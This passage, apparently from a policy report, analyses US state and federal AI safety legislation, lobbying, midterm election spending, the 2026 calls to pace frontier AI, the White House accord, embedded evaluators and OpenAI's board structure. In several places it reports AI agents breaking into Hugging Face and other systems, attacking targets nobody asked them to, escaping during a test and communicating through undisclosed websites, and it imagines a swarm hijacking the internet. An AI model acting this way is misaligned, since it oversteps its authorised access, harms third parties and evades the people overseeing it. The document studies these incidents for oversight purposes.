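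Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta's main concern was that it could be held liable for what strangers did with Llama, an open model that anyone can download and modify. That is a serious problem for any liability rule, but Meta also had a commercial interest in defeating the bill. Elon Musk wrote on X that "all things considered" California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. He had warned about AI for years, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a law that restrained a rival.

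In a letter that July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company asked him to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop officials from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. Instead, it wanted developers to be liable after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans counting as evidence of whether they had taken reasonable care. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a disaster, though the state could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this.

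Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a new agency might enforce the wrong ones, while liability would give companies a reason to find the right ones. Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, but less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so spending up to that amount to remove the risk would be worthwhile for society. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, which makes its own expected loss $50 million and gives it a financial reason to spend only that much. The amendments made the bill easier for developers to accept by weakening the provisions for enforcement before such a disaster.

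Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a "false sense of security". Size is a crude measure of danger, but the bill's computing threshold alone probably did not decide the veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold and much lighter duties.

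### The laws that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue that year. The law does not require developers to withhold a dangerous model, so a developer that describes the model's risks honestly and follows its own framework can legally release one.

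Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI opposed the law at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By September 2026 OpenAI was pushing to toughen the law by requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had breached. This duty would apply to incidents like OpenAI's own at Hugging Face, so it could burden the company.

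New York's RAISE Act changed more on its way to becoming law. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers must comply from January 2027. Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which requires independent checks of key disclosures, according to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

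Two California laws of September 2026 concern the organisations and auditors that assess AI, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, but does not itself oblige developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

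| Bill | Main duty | Companies' positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Take reasonable care against catastrophe; no release at unreasonable risk | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it; Musk backed it | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI opposed at first, now supports | Signed September 2025 |
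| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version | Signed December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar disclosures, with independent audits | OpenAI supports | Advanced by July 2026 |
| SB 813, California | State criteria for independent assessors | OpenAI endorsed September 2026 | Signed September 2026 |
| AB 1405, California | Registry and standards for AI auditors | OpenAI endorsed September 2026 | Signed September 2026 |
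| FRONTIER Act, US House | Disclosure, audits and incident reports; limits on state law | OpenAI praised an earlier draft | Under revision, December 2026 |

OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, too late to affect the votes because the legislature had already passed both bills. Newsom signed them the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The endorsement marked a change of view, because in July Lehane had warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI said it had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

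### Transparency, limits on release and liability

Transparency duties are the easiest for large developers to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety frameworks before any state required it, so a law that makes rivals do the same adds little to their burden. Such duties are still useful because a company that must publish its framework finds it harder to weaken a promise quietly, and officials who receive incident reports do not have to rely on journalists to uncover incidents. Mandatory audits are more demanding because an outsider may find that a developer has broken its own rules.

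*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had enough expertise, it would also have to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

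This is much weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal, which would have let the agency refuse a licence. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the change. A new agency may lack the staff and equipment to judge advanced models, and if it has the power to block releases, it can hold them up just by working slowly. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 came ten days after the blueprint and showed how abruptly officials can act. Even after that order, Anthropic wanted government to have the power to block unsafe releases.

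On liability, OpenAI wrote in the blueprint that federal law should "not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection, such as for a developer that has passed an audit. We therefore learn little from a company's support for "regulation" until it specifies who can stop a release and who pays if the release goes wrong.

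### The attempts to override state law

Axios (2025) observed in an interview with Lehane that by March 2025 leading companies had moved from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. In proposals to the White House that month, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

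Republicans in Congress then tried to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, calling it too blunt, and asked instead for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, and the administration turned to other methods. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points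 out that none of these measures was a statute.

xAI used the courts as well. It sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important requirements for safety and testing. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can put pressure on a legislature without winning, although Colorado may have had other reasons to rewrite its law.

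In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. An AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward". The two members introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI or protections for children.

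After the November elections, Trahan proposed changing the form of pre-emption from a federal "ceiling", which states can't exceed, to a "floor", which lets them keep stricter laws but not weaker ones. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the three-day deadline would still apply under a floor, but a ceiling would override it. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

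A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. If a state demands reports in three days but no audits, and Congress demands both audits and reports in 15 days, someone has to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Comparing clause by clause protects the public more but preserves many of the differences companies complain about.

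### One rulebook or a shield

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues for a single standard. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Some rules conflict. A company may have to check users' ages while a related rule restricts the personal data it could use to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers warned at a December panel that small businesses would suffer most and that some services might withdraw from states with difficult rules.

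A patchwork of state laws does burden small companies more where compliance has a fixed cost. If lawyers and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 million spends 10% of it, while Anthropic would have spent about 0.04% of its 2025 revenue. A patchwork can thus protect the largest firms from competitors, and it also takes up engineers' time that might otherwise go into safety. But this argument applies mainly to laws on chatbots, hiring or consumer protection. The state laws on catastrophic risk place their main duties on a few large developers, so they put little burden on a start-up far from the frontier.

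CCIA's estimate of the benefits of pre-emption is less persuasive. The group estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. If state laws slow adoption much less than CCIA assumes, most of the saving disappears.

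Opponents fear that a weak national law would let developers be seen as regulated while protecting them from states that wanted to do more. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so a state that gives up its powers may wait a long time for something better. State laws have also improved as legislators learned from each other. Illinois, for example, added audits to what California and New York had required. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that even the three-year limit was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

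Fiefia nevertheless agrees that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter. Alan Butler of EPIC accepts that Congress could set a common standard as strong as the best state protections. The bipartisan National Governors Association took a similar middle position on 22 November. It wants Washington to oversee national and international risks and states to keep their authority over how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A strong federal law on frontier models would give both sides much of what they want, but they disagree about whether states should surrender their powers before anyone has seen such a law.

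### OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules

On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned in December. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic disclosed its fourth hacking incident the same day, and shortly before that, OpenAI's agents were reported to have used more than ten undisclosed websites to communicate without permission.

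Stanciuc listed mandatory alignment tests before deployment among the measures OpenAI wanted Congress to impose. Lehane's post mentions such a test only as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra before wider use by its own staff. The difference matters because a law requiring models to pass such a test would limit releases. Lehane says governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, which could become a real limit, but he does not say who would enforce them. For the framework itself, he refers readers to the June blueprint, under which developers decide on releases.

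The post praises state laws and says states should keep acting until Congress does. OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism" because Congress would then copy the states. The post does not mention pre-emption, but in the blueprint and its June policy agenda, OpenAI supported overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. States would keep their powers over matters such as children's safety and energy.

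If Congress followed both documents, the national law would therefore replace the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The public would lose little if the federal version were at least as strict and Congress kept it up to date. Lehane himself wrote that harmonised rules should not be frozen. Trahan's floor would guarantee that they are not, because states could add a duty whenever Congress fell behind. Whether OpenAI accepts that floor will be a better test of its position than the September post. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month was voluntary, so it did not override any law.

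### Election money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began work in August 2025. It wants light national rules in place of state ones. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), its main committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, although the network as a whole claimed $125 million. The biggest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. One affiliate backs Democrats and another backs Republicans. A non-profit arm can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

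Public First supports stricter safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. State legislative seats can matter more than congressional ones to a company worried about state laws, and they usually cost less to contest.

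The two national networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in New York City and lost in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal filings and found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on this race.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
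|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

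The post-election figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put spending on the Bores race slightly higher than the filings did. They also show that Bores' supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so money alone does not explain his defeat.

The win rates are also weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, as did Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC it was modelled on. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*). Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and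 Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First had more success with state legislators who had written AI laws. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI Act, both won seats in the House, where they will vote on whether to override state laws like these.

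Brockman's gifts were personal, but they put OpenAI in an awkward position. The company says it supports the RAISE Act, while its president helped to pay for a campaign against the act's author. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Anthropic's position was easier to defend because it funded candidates who favoured the kinds of law it supported in public, though it was still paying to influence who would write its rules.

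The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Passing a federal law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the 60-vote rule after the results. A network that wants light rules only has to stop Congress from passing strict ones, but the state laws stay in force as long as there is no federal law.

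## The 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 people working at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Six weeks later Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of three rival developers said they agreed. None of the bills in Congress or the states provided for a slowdown, and President Trump refused one. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed an accord that covers internal controls and audits but includes no slowdown.

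### What the staff letter asked for

The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means AI systems building their successors.

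The letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown itself. Over 1,200 people had signed a day later, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The modest wording probably helped, because people who wanted to slow down at once could sign alongside people who only wanted the option. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the request should be uncontroversial, since governments that wait until they need to slow AI will be too late to lay the groundwork.

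Amodei signed the letter himself. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more concerned when he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

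### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter. He argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

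Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show such faults, so researchers can study them. He argued that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

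This argument assumes that companies can slow their work on capabilities without slowing safety research, although both use the same staff and computers. It also assumes that a year or two is enough. Amodei gave no estimate of how far the risk would fall. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei merely asserts that well-run companies can make the risk acceptable with moderate caution.

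The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

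Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. Limits on progress depended on other companies and on government support, and a global agreement depended on governments. Anthropic therefore took the only step that did not require it to slow down, although it delayed a training run two months later.

### Replies from rivals and the president

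Altman replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't commit him to any particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

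Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This proposal is much weaker because it would protect people from misuse of a released model, while Amodei's two reasons for a slowdown concern what happens inside a company before release. The Hugging Face agents escaped during a test, and AI can speed up its own development without any customer using it.

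Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). His refusal removed the government support that Amodei's second step needed.

### Competition law

A joint limit on progress could count as collusion under US antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. They claim the companies made an illegal deal when their leaders endorsed the essay, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

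The public statements are weak evidence of a deal. Amodei described some forms of coordination as legally difficult, the replies included no limit or date, and Musk expected research to continue. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to stop its executives from discussing the subject with rivals. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" for this reason.

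The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their view, developers may lobby for a limit on the pace of AI development but may not privately agree to the same limit. By that reasoning, a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown had to ask the government for one, even if the government was unlikely to agree.

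*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from GovAI, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model proves dangerous. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree to pause together under set conditions. They could also share one auditor and promise to pause if any developer's model failed the auditor's tests, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. A voluntary pause carries the least antitrust risk but gives developers no assurance that their rivals will pause too. A private agreement gives more assurance but raises the risk of lawsuits. A legal requirement avoids both problems, but a legislature must be willing to pass it.

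Part of the shared-auditor version already exists, because METR now has agreements to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI. The published terms don't require either company to pause if the other's model fails.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Even a lawful agreement would need checking, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not how fast its unreleased models are improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

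METR's six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

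Those terms are better than they might have been. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage.

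Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could achieve. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

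Krell's objection is serious because the worst events are rare. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs to find the break-ins it disclosed in July. If three of those runs had contained a break-in and evaluators had read 1,000 at random, they would have had about a 2% chance of finding one (1,000 × 3 ÷ 141,000). Evaluators need automated searches and employees who can tell them where to look. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access.

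The evaluators are also not fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still hesitate to offend a company that decides whether to invite it back.

### Chinese developers

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. These measures are part of the argument for slowing down, because a longer lead over China gives the leading companies more time to spend on safety.

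That time may be short. The freely downloadable models that Epoch AI estimates are about four months behind the leading ones include some Chinese models. If all the leading American developers stopped for a year and the makers of these Chinese models continued at the same speed, the Chinese makers would catch up after about four months. They might progress more slowly if they rely on copying the leaders' models. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead, but he also says two companies dominate progress at the frontier, so the rest of the American industry may be behind as well.

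Chinese commentary was hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". China has reason to be suspicious of a plan that asks it to cooperate while denying it chips. The best answer to that suspicion is that China would also suffer if nobody could control the most advanced systems, so an agreement could benefit it even if it remained behind America in AI. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help contain an accident but would not limit the pace of development.

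### What the accord says

Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The six executives committed their companies to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length.

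| Layer | What the company must do | What the provision leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Which abilities are too dangerous, and when to stop |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | The team's size and powers |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with one to assess the controls independently | Who does it, how, and what they may publish |
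| Board committee | Have independent oversight, receive reports from internal and outside reviewers, and make sure problems are fixed | What happens if the committee fails to act |

The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against standards the company did not write. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The accord does say that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards.

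Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. Her question is still fair, because a company could meet the accord's wording by choosing a lenient reviewer.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that their companies were committed to its measures whether or not anyone required them, and that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The new accord is more specific about who should check a company's work, but has no better means of enforcement.

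The accord contains a weaker version of the first step in Amodei's plan, because an outside auditor does not have to work inside the company. It includes shared standards from the second step but no limit on the pace of progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", an endorsement that did not commit him to any slowdown.

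### What had happened by December

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the clearest progress on outside review. METR's team started work at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators in November. Both companies had committed to outside evaluation before the accord, so the accord deserves limited credit for this progress. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the regular meetings the accord provides for may raise antitrust concerns, and a voluntary accord cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law.

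On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Their announced task includes making sure that America "continues to lead the World", but not checking whether companies keep to the accord.

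Two of these officials also deal with the companies on other matters. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Michael wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation. Both know the industry well, but a developer may be less candid about its failures with officials who could use the information against it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two go well beyond the accord. He still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

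### Did the companies count on a refusal?

Alberto mentions readers who saw the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's IPO. A more specific charge is that the companies asked for a slowdown because they knew they would not get one. The administration's response was easy to predict because it had spent more than a year pressing for light rules and American dominance. A company whose request is refused can look responsible without changing what it does. Two and a half weeks after the essay, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president signed an accord that did not include a slowdown.

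The leading companies might also have benefited if the government had agreed. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether it would protect the leading companies from competitors depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 80. If both may gain 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the limit lasts. If the limit applies only to scores above 100, the follower can catch up.

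No public evidence shows that any of the executives counted on a refusal, and some of their conduct seems inconsistent with that. The essay drew a lawsuit within a week, and prospective investors in Anthropic could read in it that the company's main product should improve more slowly. Anthropic kept asking after Trump had refused, and delayed its own training. OpenAI had already paused some training before the essay and later shelved a finished model, though mainly in response to its own incidents. The charge fits Musk better, since he endorsed pacing while expecting research to continue at full speed.

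Any of the companies could have slowed down alone, but Anthropic had already argued, when it withdrew its promise to pause, that this would let less careful rivals take the lead. The argument is stronger when the lead is small. If the leader would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15, a year's pause by the leader alone delays the first dangerous model by three months, while a year's pause by both delays it by 12. In a close race, then, a leader that pauses alone gives up a great deal for a short delay. A pause by the company in second place causes no delay, unless the leader was hurrying because of that company.

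A company that pauses alone can still influence others. Amodei argues in the November essay that companies copy responsible practices once recruits and customers ask for them, and Altman matched the promise of evaluators almost at once. But a company gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by going a year without new models, so rivals may not copy a pause as readily. Amodei thinks staying ahead makes Anthropic's example more powerful, but he concedes that it also accelerates the whole field.

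The argument against one company pausing alone also leaves out accidents. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems. A company that pauses its riskiest training and tests prevents such break-ins by its own agents during the pause, whatever its rivals do.

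## Company structures meant to resist commercial pressure

A developer that wants to slow down on its own needs its investors and staff to accept a decision that may lose them money. OpenAI and Anthropic both foresaw this and gave power over the company's leadership to people who did not have to put profit first. OpenAI's directors used that power in November 2023 but had to reverse themselves within five days. Anthropic's version has not faced such a test. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic added further protection by giving its founders a majority in most shareholder votes.

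### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which can't sell shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but kept the subsidiary under the control of the non-profit's board and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. The cap would have limited investors' returns if AGI had brought in extraordinary profits. Below the cap, investors gained from each extra dollar of profit as they would in any other company, so it did little to reduce the everyday pressure to sell.

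The board had more immediate power. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive whenever they thought the mission required it, and investors could not vote them out. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors also had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, a feature that Altman himself had helped design.

OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had lost their confidence but giving few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave (Fortune, 2026), and venture capital investors also pressed for his return. Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

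OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no one had legally overruled it, but it could not make employees work for his replacement. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable models and hardly anyone to run them. The employees would have continued their research at Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders. Even a director who thought Altman dangerous might have preferred his return to them moving to Microsoft.

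The staff also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. If employees had together owned a tenth of the company, a total collapse would have cost them $8 billion, or about $10 million each on average. But money may not have been their main reason for supporting him. Many had worked with him for years, and the board gave them little explanation for the dismissal.

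The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Fortune writes that the board's reasons reportedly included safety concerns. But WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. We therefore don't know what the staff would have done if the board had stopped a particular model and shown them why it was dangerous. Some of them did care about safety. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned six months later, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

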